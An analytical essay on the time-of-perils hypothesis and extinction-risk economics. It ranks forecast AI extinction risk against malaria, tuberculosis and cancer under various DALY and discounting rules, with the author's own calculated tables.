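Thorstad's conclusion depends on extinction risk staying high. Many people who think the risk is currently high expect it to fall sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries, a hypothesis known as the time of perils.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% this century and then drops to 1 in 100,000 a year. If humanity survives this century, it will last another 100,000 years on average. Removing this century's risk therefore adds 10% of 100,000 years, or 10,000 years, to humanity's expected future. If the risk stayed at 10% per century, removing it for this century would add only 100 years.

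More generally, let p be the risk in each of N dangerous centuries, h₁ the yearly hazard during them and h₂ the yearly hazard afterwards. Removing this century's risk gains

100 + p × (1 − p)^(N−1) × (1/h₂ − 1/h₁)

The factor (1 − p)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries.

**Years gained by removing a 10% risk this century (own arithmetic)**

| How long the danger lasts | Later hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
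|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 century | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 centuries | 690 | 6,600 | 66,000 |
| 10 centuries | 450 | 3,900 | 39,000 |
| 50 centuries | 105 | 160 | 670 |

Reducing risk now loses most of its benefit if the danger lasts a long time. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die during the year whatever happens today, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

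If the danger lasts only one century, a higher risk makes safety more valuable. If it lasts N centuries and the risk afterwards is very low, the value of a safe century peaks when the risk during the dangerous period is about 1 in N per century (own arithmetic). With ten dangerous centuries, for example, a higher risk estimate strengthens the case for safety up to about 10% per century and weakens it beyond that.

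### Will the danger fall?

Natural risk is low enough that total risk could fall a long way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on the record of large natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species survive. Pessimists think almost all of the present danger comes from technology. Ord puts natural risk at 1 in 10,000 this century and total risk at 1 in 6.

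Ord compares humanity to an adolescent whose power has outgrown its wisdom, and hopes it will become more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a fall in risk of several orders of magnitude. China and India each have more than 15% of the world's people, so even a world government would have at most a few times as many people to protect as either country does. Better institutions might give more weight to future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

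Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. Thorstad doubts that it would soon protect anyone from engineered diseases or hostile AI, which could also reach a colony on Mars. People spread across many star systems might have years of warning before a disaster reached them, but settlement on that scale is many millennia away. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to Thorstad, disputes the claim that settlement is unlikely to lower the risk enough.

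Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect a fall. In their main model, technology raises both income and danger, and society can give up some consumption to reduce the danger:

h = c × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, and c, α and β are constants. While people are poor, they give up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. As they grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so they give up a growing share of their possible consumption for safety. The hazard rises at first and then falls, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve.

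Long-term survival requires the hazard to fall quickly. If it falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is years from now, the total risk still grows without limit and extinction is certain. In the model, the hazard falls fast enough only if μ, the rate at which extra consumption loses value, is above 1. In that case, the value of the future approaches a ceiling, while the benefit of consuming 1% more keeps shrinking. On the best path, that benefit stays in proportion to the hazard multiplied by the value of the future, so the hazard must also shrink. With μ at 1.5, the hazard halves each time consumption quadruples.

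Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a hazard that is 0.1% a year today, Stern's figure, rises for about 25 more years and then declines. In this simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a human-made extinction. If the hazard stayed at 0.1% forever, as Stern assumes, the chance of surviving forever would be zero. If natural extinction risk is 1 in 870,000 a year, preventing a 1% chance of extinction today adds about 5,700 years to humanity's expected survival time in the simulation, compared with 10 years under Stern's constant rate (own arithmetic).

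However, the simulated hazard falls by only 0.4% a year in the long run, so it would take more than a thousand years to drop from its peak to 1 in 100,000 (own arithmetic). Safety today is still very valuable because the total danger over those centuries is moderate.

Thorstad called an earlier version of the model, by Aschenbrenner alone, one of the best arguments for a time of perils. But he objected that it made consumption the source of danger, when pessimists mostly fear new technology. The later model makes the hazard depend directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this answers the objection. Thorstad also doubts that safety spending always makes people safer, since a system for deflecting asteroids, for example, could be used to aim one at the Earth.

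The assumption of a sensible planner is harder to defend. Each country would rather let others pay for safety, and much of the benefit goes to people who cannot vote. Growiec and Prettner note that poor coordination could prevent the fall in risk. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that countries afraid of conquest may build dangerous weapons however rich they are.

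The danger may also come from inventing technologies rather than from having them. Stopping development might then keep humanity safe, and faster economic growth would not clearly help. In the 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that stopping is not safe if risky technology already exists. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

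Thorstad leaves out the argument that advanced AI could end the time of perils by managing the other dangers. In the comments on *Summary*, a 2023 forum post by Riley Harris about Thorstad's paper, Larks objects that this is the main reason most people expect risk to fall. Another commenter, titotal, replies that it is wishful thinking to suppose AI would push all risks almost to zero forever, and calculates that if AI permanently halved a risk of 20% per century, the expected future would grow from four centuries to nine.

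In the same discussion, Wei Dai asks what could keep the risk at 10% per century forever. Once people have invented nearly everything they can, they could build defences against every known danger without being surprised by new technologies. A lasting risk would require a threat that people could not stop or lacked the resources to stop, and Wei Dai puts the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20%. This estimate is a guess, and it gives little indication of how many dangerous centuries would come first.

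### When nobody knows the hazard

An uncertain hazard works like an uncertain discount rate, so averaging over the possibilities gives a rate that falls with time. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's hazard rate of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%, the averaged rate starts at 0.055% a year and falls toward 0.01%.

**Survival when the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01% a year (own arithmetic)**

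| Years from now | Chance of survival at 0.1% | Average chance | Constant hazard that gives the same average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 90.5% | 94.7% | 0.054% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.6% | 0.045% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 18.4% | 0.017% |
| 100,000 | practically nil | 1 in 44,000 | 0.011% |

There is almost no chance of a future beyond 10,000 years if the hazard is certain to be 0.1%, but a substantial chance if the lower hazard is equally likely. The expected length of the future is then the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, uses the same two estimates to argue that the right rate for the distant future is much closer to Ng's than to Stern's.

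This raises the value of preventing a fixed 0.1% chance of extinction from one year to 5.5 years. But it does not change the value of a completely safe century, which gains 100 years whether the constant hazard is high or low, and so gains 100 years on average.

Doubt about whether the danger will fall has a much larger effect. Suppose the risk is 10% this century, with a 95% chance that it stays at 10% per century and a 5% chance that it drops next century to 1 in 100,000 a year. Making this century safe then gains an expected 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 10,000, or about 600 years. Even a 1% chance of such a drop doubles the gain from 100 years to 200 (own arithmetic). Doubting the arguments for a time of perils therefore lowers the value of safety much less than being certain that the danger will last.

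### Saving lives with lasting effects

Saving lives now may also add people to the distant future, depending on how the population responds to a loss. Alexandrie and Eden compare disasters using what they call the long-term value ratio. This is the percentage of all present and future lives that a disaster destroys, divided by the percentage of present lives it destroys. For extinction, both percentages are 100%, so the ratio is 1. For a war that kills half of humanity, the ratio could be almost zero or more than 1.

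In a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit the population, survivors of a disaster can raise more children, and the population eventually returns to its former size. If humanity has a long future, the ratio for a disaster short of extinction is close to zero. In a model where social customs determine family size, survivors have no more children than before, so a population cut in half stays at half the size it would otherwise have been, and the ratio is 1.

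In a third model, by the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, a smaller workforce earns higher wages, so parents can afford more children but lose more pay for the time they spend raising them. With standard values, the population partly recovers from losses below 13%, while larger losses grow over time. The ratio is highest when a disaster kills about 35% of people. Alexandrie and Eden warn against drawing strong conclusions from these numbers.

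Their main result concerns disasters that destroy people and capital in the same proportion. If a nuclear war killed half of humanity and destroyed half of its factories, roads and houses, each survivor would have about as much capital and earn about as much as before. In standard economic models, survivors would have the same number of children as they would have had without the war, and the population would stay half as large permanently.

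The same reasoning applies to saving lives. Alexandrie and Eden suggest paying about $5,000 to save a life with bed nets and adding $40,000 of capital, roughly the world average per person, so that the person's descendants do not make others poorer. For $45,000, the population would be one person larger for as long as humanity lasts. They estimate this saves about 1,000 times as many future lives per dollar as biosecurity, using a published estimate for biosecurity and assuming the model holds indefinitely.

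A lasting extinction risk does not affect this comparison, because it shortens both benefits equally. At $45,000 for each permanent addition, the population of eight billion is worth $360 trillion, so a programme that cuts extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points is equally cost-effective at $360 billion. The biosecurity estimate that Alexandrie and Eden use implies a cost of about $500 trillion for a cut of that size. Shulman and Thornley's package costs $400 billion for an equal cut in the risk of catastrophes that need not cause extinction (own arithmetic).

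## AI risk ranked against malaria, tuberculosis and cancer

About 8.2 billion people are alive, so dividing a disease's yearly deaths by 8.2 billion gives the yearly probability of AI-caused extinction that would produce the same number of expected deaths.

Tuberculosis killed 1.13 million people in 2025 by the newest estimate, from a World Health Organization report covered in EconoTimes' *India Meets WHO TB Death-Reduction Goal Five Years Late* (2026).

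**Extinction risk with the same expected deaths as each disease (own arithmetic)**

| Disease | Deaths a year | Risk per year | Risk per decade | Risk per century |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Malaria | 0.6 million | 0.0073% | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| Tuberculosis | 1.13 million | 0.014% | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| Cancer | 10 million | 0.12% | 1.2% | 11% |

Someone who counts only deaths and thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within ten years should rank it above malaria and tuberculosis but slightly below cancer.

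### Forecasts of AI extinction risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters, who had good records on shorter-range questions, and 89 experts made predictions and tried to persuade one another, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

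Multiplying each forecast by 8.2 billion and dividing by the number of years from 2022 gives an average yearly toll.

**The 2022 forecasts as expected deaths (last column: own arithmetic)**

| Forecasters | Window ends | Extinction risk from AI | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Superforecasters | 2030 | 0.0001% | 1,000 |
| Superforecasters | 2050 | 0.03% | 88,000 |
| Superforecasters | 2100 | 0.38% | 400,000 |
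| Domain experts | 2030 | 0.02% | 205,000 |
| Domain experts | 2050 | 1.1% | 3.2 million |
| Domain experts | 2100 | 3% | 3.2 million |

By the experts' figures, AI's expected toll is about a third of malaria's if the window ends in 2030. If it ends in 2050 or 2100, the toll is five times malaria's and almost three times tuberculosis's, but a third of cancer's. The experts thought most of the danger lay after 2030, and their forecasts imply an average of 4.4 million deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 (own arithmetic). A government can reasonably use the short window to learn what might kill people before its next election, but it needs a longer one to decide whether to start research now on a danger it expects in the 2040s.

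The superforecasters' figures imply fewer expected deaths a year from AI than from malaria in every period. Even between 2050 and 2100, when they thought the danger would be greatest, the expected toll from AI is about 570,000 deaths a year (own arithmetic).

Extending the time window can also lower the calculated value of reducing a risk, because later deaths are discounted more. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the superforecasters' figures, with a life valued at $7 million and a discount rate of 3%. Removing a hundredth of the AI extinction risk is worth $3.4 billion to the United States if the window ends in 2050 and $10.5 billion if it ends in 2100. But for AI catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity, the value falls from $8.4 billion to $5.9 billion. The calculation puts every death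 in the last year of the window, so moving the end from 2050 to 2100 divides the weight of each death by 4.4. The forecast extinction risk rises 13-fold, which more than makes up for this, but the risk of the smaller catastrophe only triples. In reality, the longer window includes every death in the shorter one, so its value can't be lower.

The 2022 forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Their predictions for the price of computing and the cost of the largest training run had already proved wrong when the organisers summarised the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in one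 a year later.

The superforecasters' low figures also depended partly on their doubts about AGI. When asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk by 2100. That would mean at least 1.6 million expected deaths a year (own arithmetic), more than tuberculosis causes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers of a newer panel, questioned in May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's answers depend heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030. Slow progress means AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress means it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

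**The 2026 expert forecasts, with the fewest deaths they imply (deaths: own arithmetic)**

| Window ends | Risk, slow progress | Minimum deaths a year | Risk, rapid progress | Minimum deaths a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 150,000 | 1% | 1.8 million |
| 2050 | 1% | 330,000 | 5% | 1.7 million |
| 2100 | 2% | 220,000 | 10% | 1.1 million |

These death tolls are minimums because they assume that each catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity. If each killed everyone, the tolls would be ten times as high, and under rapid progress AI would rank above cancer in all three time windows.

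Forecasts from the 2022 tournament give a rough way to narrow this range. Its experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and the chance of extinction at 3%, which implies that about one catastrophe in four would end in extinction. If the same share applied to the 2026 forecasts, extinction alone would account for about 550,000 expected deaths a year with slow progress and 2.8 million with rapid progress (own arithmetic). The first figure is slightly below annual deaths from malaria, and the second is well above those from tuberculosis.

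A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely it was, with no end date, that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). If the whole risk were extinction and were spread evenly over a century, the median would imply 4.1 million expected deaths a year and the mean 13.3 million (own arithmetic). Cancer's annual death toll falls between the two.

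The mean is a better basis than the median for estimating an expected burden. Someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right should average their probabilities, and the median ignores how high the highest answers are. But those answers may come from researchers who think disempowerment is likely and extinction much less likely, and disempowered people may live out their lives. The mean also hides very wide disagreement, since the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

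Kauk asked 241 language models the same question, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys, so this agreement is little reason to trust the figure.

The highest recent short-term estimate comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that in September 2026 he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. A 10% chance works out to 82 million expected deaths a year, more than the 60 million people who now die each year from all causes. AI would rank below cancer only if the true risk were less than an eighth of that 10%, and below malaria only if it were less than a 137th (own arithmetic).

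Hubinger presented the figure as a personal view: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*). People who think AI is extremely dangerous may be more likely to choose safety work, so a survey of safety specialists would probably produce high estimates. Surveys of AI researchers, by contrast, may include too many optimists about the field, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which also warns that different wordings of a question produce substantially different answers.

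Hubinger's estimate can affect the ranking even for readers who think it is probably wrong. Someone who gives it a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise thinks the risk is zero, should still expect 820,000 deaths a year from AI (own arithmetic), more than from malaria.

### Break-even risks under five rules

Counting life-years changes the break-even points because the diseases kill people at different ages. The calculations here use the same rough averages as the section on disease burden: 75 years lost per malaria death, 40 for tuberculosis and 25 for cancer. People now alive have about 40 years left on average.

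If everyone died, DALY rules would count only the remaining years of people now alive. The other rules also count all later generations, assuming a constant population of 8.2 billion. At a discount rate of 1.5%, for example, the whole future is worth 66.7 present years for each person alive, so extinction loses 547 billion life-years. At the same rate, the 40 years lost in a tuberculosis death are worth 30.1, so 1.13 million deaths a year lose 34 million life-years. The break-even extinction risk is therefore 34 million divided by 547 billion, or 0.0062% a year.

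**Yearly extinction risk with the same burden as each disease (own arithmetic)**

| Rule | Years lost per person in extinction | Malaria | Tuberculosis | Cancer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DALYs, undiscounted | 40 | 0.014% | 0.014% | 0.076% |
| DALYs, discounted at 3% | 23.3 | 0.0094% | 0.014% | 0.092% |
| All generations, discounted at 1.5% | 66.7 | 0.0049% | 0.0062% | 0.038% |
| All generations, Stern's 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.00053% | 0.00054% | 0.0030% |
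| All generations, no pure time preference, later hazard of 1 in 100,000 a year | 100,000 | 0.0000055% | 0.0000055% | 0.00003% |

Discounting future years of life at 3% when calculating DALYs makes it easier for AI risk to outrank malaria and harder for it to outrank cancer, because discounting most reduces the DALYs counted for deaths in which many distant years are lost. The break-even point for each disease changes by no more than about a third.

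Including later generations lowers the break-even risk substantially only if the discount rate is low. At 3%, all generations together are worth 33.3 present years per person, compared with 23.3 for people now alive, so the break-even risk for malaria falls only from 0.0094% to 0.0065%. With no pure time preference and a low hazard in later years, including them divides the break-even risks by 2,500, and a risk of 1 in 18 million a year is enough to outweigh malaria.

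The bottom row assumes that the annual risk drops to 1 in 100,000 right after the year in question. If humanity instead faced ten dangerous centuries with a 10% risk in each, the break-even points would be about 2.8 times as high, still far below Stern's. If the risk stayed at 10% per century forever, a possibility Thorstad thinks a pessimist should take seriously, the break-even points would be almost the same as Stern's.

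Superforecasters' estimates from the 2022 tournament suggest a value between these two. Their median forecasts were a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes and a 0.38% chance from AI. Subtracting the AI figure leaves about 0.008% a year for all other causes, less than a tenth of Stern's hazard. If that rate were permanent, the break-even for malaria would be about 0.00004% a year (own arithmetic). Subtracting medians is crude, and nobody in the tournament forecast the hazard for the centuries after 2100.

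These figures leave out illness and AI disasters that people survive. Including illness would raise the break-even points slightly, because most of the burden of all three diseases comes from early death. Including smaller AI disasters would lower them. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion of damage. An event near that threshold would not affect a comparison with diseases that kill hundreds of thousands of people every year.

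### A catastrophe 10 or 40 years away

If the disease deaths occur now and the extinction risk comes later, discounting makes AI less likely to rank first. At a rate of 3%, a catastrophe 40 years away counts about 30% as much as one today, so the break-even risk is 3.3 times as high.

**Risk in one future year with the same burden as one year of disease now (own arithmetic)**

| Rule | Malaria, 10 years | Malaria, 40 years | Tuberculosis, 10 years | Tuberculosis, 40 years | Cancer, 10 years | Cancer, 40 years |
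|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DALYs, 3% | 0.013% | 0.031% | 0.019% | 0.046% | 0.12% | 0.31% |
| All generations, 1.5% | 0.0057% | 0.0090% | 0.0072% | 0.011% | 0.044% | 0.069% |
| All generations, 0.1% | 0.00053% | 0.00055% | 0.00055% | 0.00056% | 0.0030% | 0.0031% |

When DALYs are not discounted, the break-even points are the same at every date, and the low hazard in later periods changes them by less than 0.1%.

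Counting only people alive today raises the break-evens even without discounting. In the simple population used for Shulman and Thornley's argument, those people have 77% of their remaining life-years left to lose after ten years and 25% after 40 years. The malaria break-even therefore rises from 0.014% to 0.018% for a catastrophe in ten years and 0.055% for one in 40 years, and the cancer break-even reaches 0.30% at 40 years (own arithmetic). At 40 years, excluding people not yet born has about the same effect on the cancer comparison as discounting DALYs at 3%.

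Discounting does not affect the comparison between two burdens that fall in the same year. An analyst who compares extinction in 2066 with malaria deaths in 2066 multiplies both by the same discount factor, which cancels. The table above therefore suits a ministry deciding whether to treat patients now or guard against a threat 40 years away, but it does not show that AI will be a smaller problem than malaria in 2066.

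Disease tolls will also change by then. Tuberculosis deaths fell by 35% worldwide between 2015 and 2025, according to IANS's *Tuberculosis deaths decline 38 pc in India since 2015* (2026). That is about 4.3% a year. If that rate continued, tuberculosis would kill about 200,000 people in 2066, and an extinction risk of 0.0025% in that year would mean the same number of expected deaths (own arithmetic).

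### Giving disease the same horizon

The break-even table favors AI risk in one respect, because it counts the loss of the whole human future from extinction but only one year of deaths from each disease. Malaria will keep killing people after that year, and eradicating it would protect every later generation.

Measuring the harm from AI and malaria over a longer period does not by itself change their ranking. If both remain as dangerous as they are now, ten years of each is about ten times as bad as one, so the break-even yearly risk stays the same. The ranking can change only if one danger outlasts the other.

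Suppose AI poses a one-time risk of extinction in the near future, while malaria would go on killing 600,000 people a year for as long as humanity exists. Without discounting, malaria destroys 45 million life-years in every future year, and extinction would destroy 8.2 billion. Both losses last equally long, so the length of the future does not affect the comparison. The expected losses are equal if the total risk of extinction from AI is 45 million divided by 8.2 billion, or 0.55%. The figure is also 0.55% for tuberculosis and 3.0% for cancer (own arithmetic).

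Discounting has little effect on this comparison because it reduces both the value of a future without malaria and the loss from human extinction. At a 3% discount rate, a total AI risk of 0.22% would match malaria, and 2.1% would match cancer (own arithmetic). The choice of discounting rule changes malaria's break-even by a factor of 2.5, compared with 2,500 in the one-year comparison.

Treating disease this way means that AI risk must be larger to outrank it. A total risk of 0.1% in the near future would outrank a year of malaria under every rule in the break-even table, but it would not outrank permanent malaria. Without discounting, the experts' 2022 forecast of 3% by 2100 would rank about equal to permanent cancer, and Hubinger's 10% would be more than three times as large.

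This result depends on the disease lasting as long as humanity would, which looks unlikely for tuberculosis. If tuberculosis deaths keep falling by 4.3% a year, all future deaths will add up to about 23 years at the present level, or 26 million people. The expected burden of near-term extinction would then equal that of all remaining tuberculosis at a total extinction risk of 0.11% with a 1.5% discount rate, 0.012% with Stern's 0.1%, and about 1 in 780,000 with a low later hazard (own arithmetic). The discount rate again matters greatly because only the loss from extinction now extends into the distant future.

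Malaria gives less reason for confidence. The World Health Organization estimated 282 million cases in 2024, nine million more than the year before, and allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026) lists climate change, biological resistance and shrinking aid among the obstacles. Even so, it's hard to believe that malaria will persist for 100,000 years if humanity survives that long.

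Forecasts of AI risk already account for the precautions the forecaster expects people to take. Some members of the 2026 panel gave lower estimates partly because they expected warning events to prompt protective rules before an AI disaster could kill a tenth of humanity. For a fair comparison, malaria forecasts should likewise estimate how many people the disease will kill given the vaccines and treatments that researchers are likely to develop. Projecting malaria deaths forward at today's level assumes that people will never respond to the disease any better than they do now.

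Equal treatment also applies to descendants. Alexandrie and Eden raise the possibility that each child saved from malaria leaves the population one person larger for as long as humanity lasts. If so, the loss from one child's death is one 8.2-billionth of the loss from extinction, and the yearly break-even for malaria returns to 0.0073%, the figure from counting deaths, at every discount rate. This adds little to the value of preventing cancer deaths because most people who die of cancer are past having children. With a low later hazard, a year of malaria deaths would then count for far more than a year of cancer deaths.

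### Where each choice changes the ranking

Each choice can change whether AI ranks above a disease only if the yearly risk lies between the two break-even points the choice produces. The ranges below compare AI with one year of disease.

**Yearly AI extinction risks at which a choice reverses the ranking (own arithmetic)**

| Choice | AI against malaria | AI against cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
| DALYs at 0% or 3% | 0.0094–0.014% | 0.076–0.092% |
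| People alive or all generations, at 3% | 0.0065–0.0094% | 0.064–0.092% |
| All generations, at 0.1% or 1.5% | 0.00053–0.0049% | 0.0030–0.038% |
| No pure time preference, with a permanent hazard of 0.1% or a later hazard of 1 in 100,000 | 0.0000055–0.00053% | 0.00003–0.0030% |
| People alive or all generations, undiscounted, later hazard of 1 in 100,000 | 0.0000055–0.014% | 0.00003–0.076% |
| Catastrophe now or in 40 years, DALYs at 3% | 0.0094–0.031% | 0.092–0.31% |

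The ranges for tuberculosis are close to those for malaria, except that discounting DALYs at 3% never changes whether tuberculosis ranks above or below AI risk. In these rough figures, a tuberculosis death takes away 40 years of life, the same as the average death in an extinction, so discounting reduces both losses by the same proportion.

AI risk ranks first under all of these rules if it is above about 0.31% a year, or 3% a decade, and last under all of them if it is below 0.0000055% a year. Most published forecasts fall between these thresholds, as the next table shows. The table spreads each forecast evenly over its window and compares it with the diseases over the same years, assuming they stay at their present level.

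**AI's place among the four causes, from 1st (largest burden) to 4th (own arithmetic)**

| Forecast | Yearly risk | DALYs, 0% or 3% | All generations, 1.5% | Stern's 0.1% | Low later hazard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Superforecasters, to 2030 | 0.000013% | 4th | 4th | 4th | 2nd |
| Superforecasters, to 2050 | 0.0011% | 4th | 4th | 2nd | 1st |
| Superforecasters, to 2100 | 0.0049% | 4th | level with malaria | 1st | 1st |
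| Domain experts, to 2030 | 0.0025% | 4th | 4th | 2nd | 1st |
| Domain experts, to 2050 | 0.039% | 2nd | level with cancer | 1st | 1st |
| Domain experts, to 2100 | 0.038% | 2nd | level with cancer | 1st | 1st |
| Hubinger, next decade | over 1% | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |

On the superforecasters' estimate of risk to 2100, lowering the discount rate from 1.5% to 0.1% moves AI from level with malaria to above cancer. Extending the window also raises AI's rank. Under DALY rules, AI ranks last on the experts' figures if the window ends in 2030 and second if it ends in 2050. No choice of rule affects Hubinger's estimate, where the only dispute is about the probability.

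### Burden and value for money

The good that a billion dollars does depends on both the size of the burden and the fraction of it that the money removes. Cancer destroys more than five times as many life-years as malaria, but bed nets avert a DALY at a small fraction of the price that rich countries accept for treatment.

At Duffy's figure of 19 DALYs per $1,000, a billion dollars of bed nets would avert 19 million DALYs, if the programme stayed as effective at that scale. Under undiscounted DALY rules, work on AI would match this if a billion dollars lowered the chance of extinction by 0.0058 percentage points. That is about 1/500 of the experts' 3% risk to 2100, 1/66 of the superforecasters' 0.38%, and 1/1,700 of Hubinger's 10% (own arithmetic). Clatterbuck reports a range of 0.001 to 0.1 points for projects researchers consider effective, so an AI project could do several times better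 or several times worse than bed nets.

Shulman and Thornley's test is much easier to pass than a comparison with bed nets. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* estimates that, at $7 million a life, removing a hundredth of the AI extinction risk before 2050 is worth $89 billion worldwide on the superforecasters' figures. A commenter there suggests replacing the $7 million with the roughly $5,000 it costs to save a life with bed nets. The value is then about $64 million on the superforecasters' figures, or $2.3 billion on the experts' (own arithmetic). Any programme that costs more than that value for the same cut in risk would save fewer people alive today than the same money spent on bed nets.

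The tournament's superforecasters estimated a much lower risk of extinction from AI than the experts did, but *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that both groups still made AI a priority for additional resources.
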